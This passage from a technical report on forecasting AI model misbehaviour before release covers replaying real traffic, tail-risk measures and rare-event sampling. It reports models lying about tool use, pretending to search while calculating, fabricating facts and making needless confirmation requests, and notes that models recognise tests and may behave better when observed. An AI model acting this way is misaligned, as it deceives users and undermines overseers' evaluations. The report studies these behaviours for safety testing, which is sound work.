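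A classifier can supply the weights instead. If it is trained on equal numbers of test and deployment conversations and gives a conversation a probability c of coming from deployment, the weight is c/(1 − c). Suh and Chang tried something close to this by selecting conversations with matching classifier scores, and most of the differences in topic and purpose disappeared as well. The price is a smaller effective sample. If the classifier's guess is right for a share a of each dataset, then

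n_eff/n ≤ 1 / ( a²/(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/a ),

which is about 24% at an accuracy of 83%. This method also needs deployment conversations to train on, and it cannot correct for anything users leave out of their messages, such as failing kidneys.

### Replaying past conversations through a new model

A developer with logs of real traffic can avoid most of this reweighting by testing on that traffic. Williams and colleagues call their version Deployment Simulation. They take a random user message from recent traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as assisting with violence or inventing the results of a web search. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same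 grader labels its real replies so the developer can check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tested the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set.

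Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The second uses OpenAI's existing tests on challenging prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic, so Williams and colleagues converted them into estimates of real rates. For each behaviour, they fitted a line between the logarithms of past test scores and past real rates. This second baseline is fragile because each line has two parameters and is fitted to only three earlier models.

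Deployment Simulation was good at predicting large changes. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, including those the challenging prompts do not cover, it predicted the direction correctly for 84% of large changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error of the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

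The comparison with the previous model's rates was less favourable to the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 behaviours. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. The registered test, which averages a likelihood score over all behaviours, showed no advantage (p = 0.66). Compared with the challenging prompts, the simulation was more accurate for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes and do not count the result as confirmatory. The forecasts filed before the release had no significant advantage over either baseline (p = 0.64 and 0.13). If a new model behaves much like its predecessor, the predecessor's rates are about as good a forecast and require no simulation.

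The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the three with the worst errors among behaviours with at least ten cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless requests for confirmation) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
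| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser to do sums while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, and none was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5. Twenty behaviours from one release are not enough to establish a bias, but a cautious evaluator would extend the range of such forecasts further upward than downward.

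Common behaviours also have the most influence on the likelihood score. The forecast rate for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6. That error is larger in relative terms than the one for fabricated facts, but it barely affects the average. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of rare and serious behaviours are accurate.

### Where the forecast errors came from

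The replay can go wrong because people start asking different things, or because the replay differs technically from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The total error is a product of two ratios:

forecast/real rate = (replay of old openings / replay of new openings) × (replay of new openings / real rate)

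The first ratio on the right side of the equation measures the shift in traffic, since only the conversation openings differ. The second ratio measures the effect of the replay environment, since the model and openings are the same. These two effects can partly cancel. Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment, and with a perfect replay the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed.

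That is encouraging for the method, but the traffic shifts in the study were mild, because each model replaced a similar one in the same product within a few months. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show robustness to a step change in what a model can do, such as a new tool that attracts new users. Traffic and behaviour also change without a new release. For the median behaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Until someone separates the causes, it seems sensible to replay the most recent traffic available.

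Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases in every group of conventional tests. Conventional tests would underestimate the risk from a model that behaves better under observation.

Agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, are harder to replay. The files and websites have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model acting on live systems could cause real damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code and to records of past tool responses, a model trying to pick out the real run was fooled 49.5% of the time, where guessing would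 give 50%. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff are unusual users, so this ratio may not hold for customers.

### The public-data version

Outsiders can run the same replay on WildChat. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. These results are surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from a self-selected group of users.

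Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting, so the data contain few situations in which a model could misreport a long task. This is another case of the missing-condition problem, and reweighting WildChat would not fix it.

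### The rarest rate a sample can show

If a behaviour occurs in each reply with probability p, the chance that n independent replies contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. An evaluator who sees no instances in n replies can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Replies without an instance | Upper limit on the rate | Instances this allows in 10 million replies |
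|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | 43 |

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

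Several things make the real limit higher than 3/n. Only cases under the condition in question count toward n. A random sample of 10,000 replies from the medication assistant includes about 100 to frail users. Even if all 100 are correct, the error rate for frail users could still be 3%. Repeated queries add less information than new ones, and a grader that catches only half of the errors doubles the limit.

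Finding a behaviour nobody has thought of takes more than one instance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4 would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. To be 95% sure that up to ten new behaviours would each appear that often, each must have a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 20 expected instances in 700,000. This is nearly seven times the 3/n limit. The assumption has little support so far. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that behaviour was fairly common in the model.

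### What the same advice does to different users

Deployment Simulation predicts how often a behaviour occurs, but not how it affects the user. Of the inputs to the loss ℓ(Q, Y, U), the replay supplies Q, Y and only the part of U that the user typed. A perfect simulation of the medication assistant would return its 1% error rate but not which users the errors reach, so the evaluator could not compute ES from it. Likewise, GPT-5.4 produced calculator hacking about ten times as often as unsafe help with self-harm, but those rates don't measure which behaviour did more damage.

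*Safe for Whom?* examines user welfare safety, its term for how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommends a moderate calorie deficit. This advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The study covered eight themes in health and personal finance, with six questions per theme modelled on Reddit posts. None of the questions revealed anything about the person asking. Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each with 14 facts such as income, debt and health. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer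 from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile.

| Average safety rating, range over the three models | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Rater knows nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Ratings of the same answers dropped by about two points once the rater knew that the user was highly vulnerable. A rater without this information can still be right on average, with the error almost entirely in the tail. If we reuse the invented shares from the medication example (90% of users with low vulnerability, 9% medium and 1% high), the average health rating is 5.15, almost the same as the 5.07 from the rater who knew nothing.

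Users who mention their circumstances may close only part of the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose either facts that professionals considered relevant or facts that 100 regular users of language models per theme said they would disclose. The two lists largely agreed, sharing an average of 4.5 out of five facts for health. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings from a rater who had not seen the profile. Real users may disclose less than they say they would, so the true improvement could be smaller.

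The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because no human expert checked o3's ratings. o3 might also have marked advice down simply because the profile sounded worrying. But low-vulnerability profiles raised the finance ratings by more than half a point, so o3 was not just reacting to the presence of a profile. The direction of the effect was the same for all three models in both domains, and is more credible than its size.

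The profiles are not a representative sample of users, so the study gives the severity under each condition but not how common each condition is. An evaluator could take the share of each condition from a survey and the frequency of bad advice from a replay, then combine them with the severity ratings. This works only if bad advice is equally common for every kind of user. It may not be, because frail people take more medicines and may ask harder questions. If the medication assistant erred in 3% of its replies to frail users instead of 1%, its overall error rate would rise only from 1% to 1.02%, which few tests would detect. Its ES at 99.9% would rise from 19 to 37.

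## Sampling over unobserved conditions

A simulation can keep track of which users meet which errors, provided the evaluator has at least a rough model of the deployment distribution. Each round follows the order of events in real use:

1. Draw a setting, then a user in that setting, then a query from that user.
2. Give the query to the AI model and record the output.
3. Draw what happens next, such as whether a nurse checks the dose, with probabilities that depend on the output and the user.
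4. Assign the loss.

After n rounds, the evaluator pools the losses, sorts them and averages the worst n(1 − α) to estimate ES.

One output per user is normally enough, because a second output for the same user adds less information than an output for a new one. If two losses under the same condition have correlation ρ, drawing m outputs per condition multiplies the variance of an estimated mean by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, compared with the same number of outputs under separate conditions. Several outputs make sense when conditions are expensive. The best number is then

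m = √( (cost of a condition / cost of an output) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If each user profile costs as much as 100 outputs because a clinician has to write it, and ρ is 0.1, this gives 30 outputs per profile.

### Scoring one reply under every condition

If the user's circumstances do not affect the reply, the evaluator can score each reply under every condition instead of drawing a user. Suppose a test of the medication assistant contains 100 errors in 10,000 replies. Each error counts as 0.9 of an error to a supervised user, 0.09 of an error to a user who is alone and 0.01 of an error to a frail user. If the evaluator uses these fractions as weights, as with a reweighted test set, ES at 99.9% equals the true value, 19.

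Scoring every error under all three conditions gives a far more stable estimate than drawing one user per reply, because only the number of errors varies between tests. A test with 90 errors gives an estimate of 17.2, and one with 110 gives 19.9. With one user drawn per reply, a test of this size has a 37% chance of containing no errors in replies to frail users.

### Averaging over conditions lowers ES

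Giving each output its average harm over all users can understate tail risk. A grader who scores replies without knowing who asked does something close to this. For the medication assistant, the average loss from an error is 2.8, so averaging gives 1% of replies a loss of 2.8 and the rest none. ES at 99.9% falls from 19 to 2.8, while ES at 99% stays at 2.8.

Averaging can lower ES or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Let L̄ = E[L | Q, Y] be the average loss from an output over the unobserved conditions. For any threshold c, the function (x − c)⁺ is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

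(L̄ − c)⁺ ≤ E[(L − c)⁺ | Q, Y]

Taking the mean over queries and outputs, dividing by 1 − α and adding c gives

c + E[(L̄ − c)⁺]/(1 − α) ≤ c + E[(L − c)⁺]/(1 − α).

This holds for every c, so the minimum of the left side over c is no greater than the minimum of the right side. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, those minima are the ES of L̄ and the ES of L, respectively. In the example at 99.9%, setting c = 2.8 makes the left side 2.8 and the right side 2.8 + 16.2 = 19.

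Averaging does not change ES at 99% because the worst 1% of replies are exactly the errors, and spreading the harm evenly among them leaves their average the same. It lowers ES at 99.9% because the worst 0.1% contains only a tenth of the errors, and averaging removes the differences that made some of them worse than others. In general, averaging leaves ES unchanged only when all the losses in each average lie on the same side of the tail boundary.

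Averaging can either raise or lower VaR. It raises the assistant's VaR at 99.9% from 1 to 2.8 and lowers its VaR at 99.99% from 10 to 2.8.

The same problem can arise when a loss value is itself an average. Suppose the loss of 100 for a frail user represents a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000 and a 90% chance of no harm. Drawing the outcome in step 3 instead of using the average raises ES at 99.9% only from 19 to 19.1, but it raises ES at 99.999% from 100 to 1,000. An evaluator who wants to estimate ES that far into the tail has to simulate outcomes as well as users.

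### When errors and users are related

Suppose the medication assistant errs only on questions about combining drugs, and gets 5% of those wrong. They make up 20% of all queries but 80% of frail users' queries, because frail people take more medicines. The overall error rate is still 1% and the user shares are the same as before. But frail users now meet errors in 4% of their replies instead of 1%, so 0.04% of all replies cause a loss of 100. These fill four tenths of the worst 0.1%, and errors to users who are alone fill the rest:

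ES at 99.9% = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46

Expected shortfall (ES) at 99.9% is up from 19, and ES at 99% rises from 2.8 to 5.7. For any error rate r among frail users between 1% and 10%, ES at 99.9% is 10 + 900r, as long as users who are alone still encounter enough errors to fill the rest of the tail. Each extra percentage point in the error rate for frail users, who make up 1% of users, therefore adds 9 to ES at 99.9%.

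A simulation that draws users and queries from separate lists would still return 19, because it would give frail users the same mix of questions as everyone else. The evaluator has to draw each query given the user, which requires some data on what frail people ask. A small survey of frail users could be more useful than a much larger test of the overall error rate.

Scoring one reply under every condition still works, but each condition has to be weighted by its share of the people who ask that question. Frail users send 0.01 × 0.8/0.2 = 4% of the questions about combining drugs, so an error in answering one counts as 0.04 of an error to a frail user. If no data link users to queries, the evaluator can only give a range for ES. A later section covers such ranges.

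### Individual losses and average risk

"The worst 1%" can mean the worst 1% of individual losses, as in the simulation above, or the 1% of queries, users or settings with the highest average risk. People often confuse the two, although they can give very different results. As an example, we can compare two systems where a harmful reply has a loss of 1 and any other reply has a loss of 0.

| System | Harmful replies | ES at 99%, individual losses | ES at 99%, average risk per query |
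|---|---|---|---|
| Every query has a 1% risk | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| One query in 100 always gets a harmful reply, the others never do | 1% | 1 | 1 |

The tail of individual losses describes how badly people get hurt, and it is the same for both systems. The tail of average risk shows whether the harm is concentrated in particular queries. An operator could make the second system safe by blocking a few queries, but filtering queries would not help with the first system.

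Let Z be the attribute of interest, such as the query or the hospital. The average risk is μ(Z) = E[L | Z], and the tail of average risk is the ES of μ(Z). Because μ(Z) is an average of losses, the proof above applies, so its ES cannot exceed the ES of the individual losses and can be much lower. The medication assistant's average loss per reply is 0.01 for supervised users, 0.1 for users who are alone and 1 for frail users. With user type as Z, ES is therefore 1 at both 99% and 99.9%, compared with 2.8 and 19 for individual losses.

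*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) interprets the ES of μ(Z) at 99% as the highest average loss in any group, defined by Z, that makes up at least 1% of the population. The evaluator does not have to list the groups in advance, which is useful because the worst-off group is often defined by a combination of attributes. In the paper's example, a model predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. Adding attributes to Z can raise the measure but never lower it, because each average then covers a narrower set of cases.

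The evaluator chooses the group size, as with the tail level. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect, which is 5% of patients in the warfarin data. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which applies the same idea to treatment effects, recommends a smaller size when the study population is not representative.

An evaluator can also set a limit on average loss and find the smallest group size at which every group stays within it. For the medication assistant with a limit of 0.05 per reply, that size is 45% of users. The mean loss over all users is 0.028, well within the limit, but some groups that include almost half of users exceed it.

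### Noise makes the worst queries look worse

The tail of average risk is harder to estimate because evaluators cannot observe a query's average risk, μ(Z), directly. Each test shows only whether one reply was harmful. Evaluators therefore need a two-level simulation, which draws n queries, then draws m replies to each and estimates the query's risk by their average loss. SHARP drew only one reply per query, so its worst 5% of queries mixes dangerous queries with less dangerous ones that happened to get a harmful reply.

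Noise in these averages inflates the estimated tail risk. Suppose every query has a true risk of exactly 1%, and the evaluator samples each query 100 times. The number of harmful replies per query then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1. By chance, 0.34% of queries produce five or more harmful replies and another 1.49% produce four. The apparent worst 1% of queries includes all those with at least five and some of those with four, and has an average measured rate of 4.4%. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that a small group of queries is more than four times as dangerous as the rest.

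| Outputs per query | Apparent average risk of the worst 1% of queries | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 1% |

Adding queries does not reduce the error, since these figures already assume an unlimited number of them. A query's true risk is the average of its noisy estimates, so by the averaging result, the ES of the true risks cannot exceed the ES of the estimates.

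The excess in the table shrinks roughly as 1/√m. It shrinks faster, as 1/m, when true risks vary smoothly from query to query. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, derive this for financial portfolios, where the outer level is a market scenario and the inner level estimates the portfolio's value in it. Translated to queries, their analysis gives

bias of ES ≈ f(v) × s²(v) / (2(1 − α)m),

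where v is the VaR of the true risks, f(v) is their density at that point, and s²(v) is the variance of a single loss for a query with risk v. Their printed formula for ES omits the factor 1/(1 − α), although the steps leading up to it include it.

For example, if the true risks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, the worst 1% of queries have an average risk of 5.6%. The formula gives a bias of 2.2 percentage points with 100 outputs per query and 0.22 points with 1,000. A direct calculation gives apparent averages of 7.5% and 5.8%, respectively, so the approximation is reasonable even with 100 outputs per query.

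### Splitting the budget

With a budget of B outputs, the evaluator has to trade off the number of queries, n, against the number of outputs per query, m. The squared bias falls as 1/m² and the variance as 1/n. Since nm = B, the total error is smallest when m grows in proportion to B^(1/3) and n in proportion to B^(2/3). The typical error then falls as B^(−1/3), more slowly than the B^(−1/2) of ordinary sampling.

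For a million outputs, the rule seems to give 10,000 queries with 100 outputs each. But it leaves out the constants of proportionality. *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation* (Broadie, Du and Moallemi, 2011) describes these constants as critical to practical performance and hard to estimate in advance. In the exponential example, the best split is about 1,250 queries with 800 outputs each. Its typical error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 percentage points for the split with 10,000 queries. Even an equal split, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 outputs each, is nearly as accurate as the best one.

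The constants differ so much from those in finance because a harmful reply is a rare yes-or-no event. In Gordy and Juneja's main example, the noise in one inner draw is about as large as the spread between scenarios, and the best m is only about 23 with a budget of 65,536 draws. For a query with a risk of 4.6%, a single output has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, while the true risks vary across queries with a standard deviation of only 1 point. The rule is more useful for expanding a test after measuring the noise in a pilot. If the budget then grows eightfold, the outputs per query should double and the number of queries should quadruple.

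All this assumes a continuous range of risks. With a few well-separated conditions, such as the three user types, enough draws will rank them correctly and the inflation largely disappears. Broadie and colleagues note that the theory for discrete scenarios is qualitatively different.

### Correcting the inflation

The simplest correction is to pick the apparent worst 1% of queries and sample new outputs for those queries only. This adds only 1% to the total number of outputs if each query gets as many as before. When all queries have a 1% risk, the new average is 1%. In the exponential example with 100 outputs per query, it is 4.3%, below the true 5.6%, because some queries were selected only by chance and some truly dangerous ones were missed. With many queries, the average from the original outputs therefore tends to be too high and the average from the new outputs too low, so reporting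 both gives a rough range, here 4.3% to 7.5%. Li and colleagues use a related correction, predicting the average risk from one part of the data and adjusting the tail estimate using the actual losses in the other part.

Shrinkage moves each query's estimated risk towards the overall mean. The usual weight on a query's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/m),

where τ² is the variance of the true risks and s² is the average variance of one loss. The evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance s²/m from the observed variance of the estimates. If every query has the same risk, τ² is close to zero and all the estimates move to 1%, as they should. In the exponential example w is 0.505, and the worst 1% come out at 4.3% again. This is too low because a shrunken estimate is the best guess for one query and averages over the risks that query might have, so its tail is too thin for the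 same reason as before. Multiplying each deviation from the mean by √w instead of w restores the correct spread and gives 5.6%. The match is so good partly because true and estimated risks have similar shapes in this example.

Gordy and Juneja recommend a jackknife, which estimates the bias from how the result changes with fewer draws. The evaluator computes the tail measure from all m outputs per query and from each half separately, then subtracts the average of the two halves from twice the full result. This cancels a bias proportional to 1/m. In their example, with a true tail probability of 1% and 32 inner draws, the bias fell from 0.09 percentage points to less than 0.003 in absolute value, though the variance rose somewhat. The correction is incomplete where the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/m. For example, if every query has a 1% risk and the evaluator samples 100 outputs per query,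 the jackknife reduces the apparent tail from 4.4% to only 2.5%.

Pooling information across similar queries can reduce the noise. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies regressions that predict the average loss from the features of a condition. If that average varies smoothly enough with the features, the error can fall as B^(−1/2) again, even with only a few draws per condition. This smoothness is doubtful for AI models, because a small change in wording can turn a harmless query into a dangerous one. A regression that treats the two queries as similar will average their losses and underestimate the harm from the dangerous one.

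### Spending draws where they matter

Evaluators can also reduce sampling by giving different queries different numbers of outputs. Suppose the evaluator wants to know what share of queries have a risk above 5%. A query with 40 harmful replies out of its first 100 needs no further testing, but one with five does. The algorithm by Broadie and colleagues always takes the next draw in the scenario where it is most likely to change the estimate. With an average of m inner draws per scenario, this reduces the bias from order 1/m to nearly 1/m², and in their experiments the algorithm performed up to a hundred times better than competing methods.

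Multilevel methods combine many estimates that take little computation with a few that take much more. The evaluator first estimates the tail from a large number of queries with few outputs each. On a smaller set of queries, they measure how much the estimate changes when the number of outputs doubles, then repeat this on ever smaller sets with ever more outputs. Adding all the changes to the first estimate gives nearly the same accuracy as using the largest number of outputs for every query. *Multilevel Nested Simulation for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Giles and Haji-Ali, 2018) compares how much computation different methods need to reach a typical error of ε.

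| Method | What it estimates | Order of cost | Cost of halving the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same m everywhere | Exceedance probability | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| Adaptive | Exceedance probability | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Multilevel | Exceedance probability | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Multilevel and adaptive | Exceedance probability | ε⁻² × (log ε)² | Slightly over 4 times |
| Multilevel | ES | ε⁻² | 4 times |

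ES takes less computation to estimate than an exceedance probability because it has no jump at the threshold. If noise pushes a query just over the threshold, the query adds a full case to an exceedance count but almost nothing to the average excess (μ − c)⁺. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the jump by integrating over one of the outer variables, which brings the computation needed for exceedance probabilities close to ε⁻² without adaptive sampling. The analysis requires the average loss to increase steadily with a continuous variable. A patient's kidney function might meet this requirement, but the wording of a query would not.

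*Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reuses one set of inner draws, here the assistant's replies, for every condition. Each reply is weighted by its probability under the condition divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. If the condition does not affect the reply, every weight is 1, and the method just scores the same replies under every condition. If the assistant sees the user's profile and adapts its answer, a few replies can dominate the result, because the probability of a long reply is a product of hundreds of token probabilities and small differences between them multiply.

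None of these methods helps much if a query's harmful outputs are so rare that m draws almost never contain one. Such queries need the sampling methods in the next section.

### When the model of conditions may be wrong

A simulation can have negligible sampling error and still misrepresent who uses the product. An evaluator with several plausible models of the conditions should compute ES separately under each before averaging. Suppose a pharmacist considers three models of the medication assistant's users equally plausible. The first is the original model. In the second, frail users ask mostly about combining drugs. In the third, half of the supervised users act before anyone checks the answer, so an error causes them 10 units of harm instead of 1.

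| Model of conditions | ES at 99% | ES at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 19 |
| Frail users ask harder questions | 5.7 | 46 |
| Half of supervision fails | 6.9 | 19 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 5.1 | 28 |

As with the uncertain error rate in the first section, a single average hides how much the models differ. The separate rows show which model is worst at each tail level and what to investigate. Someone worried about deaths should find out what frail users ask, while someone worried about the larger number of moderate harms should check whether clinicians read the answers.

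The ES of a mixture can be higher than the ES of every model in it. Suppose 2% of replies cause a loss of 10 in one model, and 0.1% cause a loss of 100 in another. ES at 99% is 10 in both. In an equal mixture, 0.05% of replies cause a loss of 100 and 1% cause a loss of 10, so ES is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. This follows from the minimum formula, because the mixture has to use one threshold c for both models, while each model's own ES uses the threshold that minimizes the formula for that model. The ES of a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the separate ES values.

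A more cautious evaluator might report the highest ES in the table. Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, examine when the worst case over models equals the risk under a single mixture weighted by someone's beliefs. This requires the measure to rank models in a consistent order, and they note that ordinary ES and VaR generally do not. The highest value and the mixture value therefore measure different things, and an evaluator who reports either should include the separate values. The highest value also depends on which models are on the list, so adding a far-fetched one can raise it substantially.

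Sampling noise can exaggerate differences between models, as it does between queries. If the evaluator draws one user per reply and simulates 10,000 replies under each model, the estimate of ES at 99.9% has a standard deviation of about 9 under the original model and 18 under the one with harder questions. The true gap between them is 27, so the gap estimated from a single run could easily be near zero or twice the true size. With a million replies per model, the standard deviations fall to 0.9 and 1.8.

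## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one query once in 10,000 attempts. If users send that query 100,000 times a year, they will receive about ten harmful replies. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The query risk, written r below, is the probability that a sampled reply to a given query is harmful.

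### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling estimates r by the share of harmful replies among n outputs. The standard error of that share is √(r(1 − r)/n), so relative to r it is

√((1 − r)/(nr)) ≈ 1/√(nr).

If each reply is harmful with probability r, a sample of n replies contains nr harmful ones on average. Estimating r with a relative error of 10% requires a sample large enough to contain about 100 harmful replies on average, however small r is.

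| Query risk | Outputs for a 100% error | For a 50% error | For a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 100 million |

An evaluator who samples a million replies to a single query, at 300 tokens (word fragments) each, has to generate 300 million tokens. Far fewer replies are needed if the evaluator accepts a 50% error, which is often good enough to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. If a smaller sample of n replies contains no harmful ones, it still gives the upper limit of 3/n on the risk, but it doesn't give an estimate.

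### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the outputs from a different model, called the proposal, which produces harmful replies more often than the model under test, called the target. Let p(y) be the probability that the target gives reply y to the query, q(y) the probability that the proposal does, and h(y) an indicator that is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) gives

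r = Σ p(y)h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw k replies from the proposal and compute

r̂ = (1/k) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ), with w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

Each term has an expected value of r, so the estimate is unbiased. The weights work like those for a reweighted test set but apply to replies instead of users. To calculate them, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities each model assigns to the successive tokens of the reply.

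The derivation requires q(y) to be above zero for every harmful reply y that the target can produce, which is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce one of these replies, the sum omits it and the estimate is too low on average.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × ( Σ p(y)²h(y)/q(y) − r² ).

The variance of the importance sampling estimate would be zero if the proposal gave only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal r, the target's probability of a harmful reply, and one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct that proposal without already knowing r, but a practical proposal should approximate it by making harmful replies common and keeping their mix similar to the target's.

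The same weights work for expected shortfall. Replacing h(y) by the excess loss (L − c)⁺ gives the expectation in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

### A good and a bad proposal

In an invented example, the medication assistant gets a question dangerously wrong once in 10,000 replies. Of the dangerous replies, 20% give ten times the right dose and 80% overlook an interaction with another drug. The table compares two proposals.

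| Reply | Target | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Missed interaction | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4999 | 2.0 |

With the balanced proposal, half of the replies are harmful and each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate averages 0.0001, which is the true risk. A sample of 100 replies gives a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs a million replies to reach the same error.

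The lopsided proposal meets the support condition, but it almost never produces a reply that misses an interaction, so a sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing none. The estimate is then about 0.00002, one fifth of the true risk, and its apparent relative error is only 3%. Another 9% of samples contain exactly one such reply, which adds 0.0008 to the estimate and makes it about eight times the true risk. The estimator is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a single run is still likely to be far from the true risk.

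The usual checks do not reveal the problem. The weights of all replies should average 1, and here the missing replies lower that average by only 0.00008. The harmful replies in the sample all have equal weights, so their effective sample size looks perfect. A better check is to compare estimates from several proposals that favour different failures. A proposal that favoured missed interactions would give an estimate of about 0.00008, which would conflict with the first estimate.

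An underestimate of this kind can substantially lower a tail measure. If an evaluator underestimated the medication assistant's errors with frail users by a factor of five, ES at 99.9% would be 11 instead of 19.

For real replies, the weights also vary within each kind of harm. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token reply changes by a factor of about 50. A typical sample misses the few replies with the largest weights.

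### Ten thousand replies to each query

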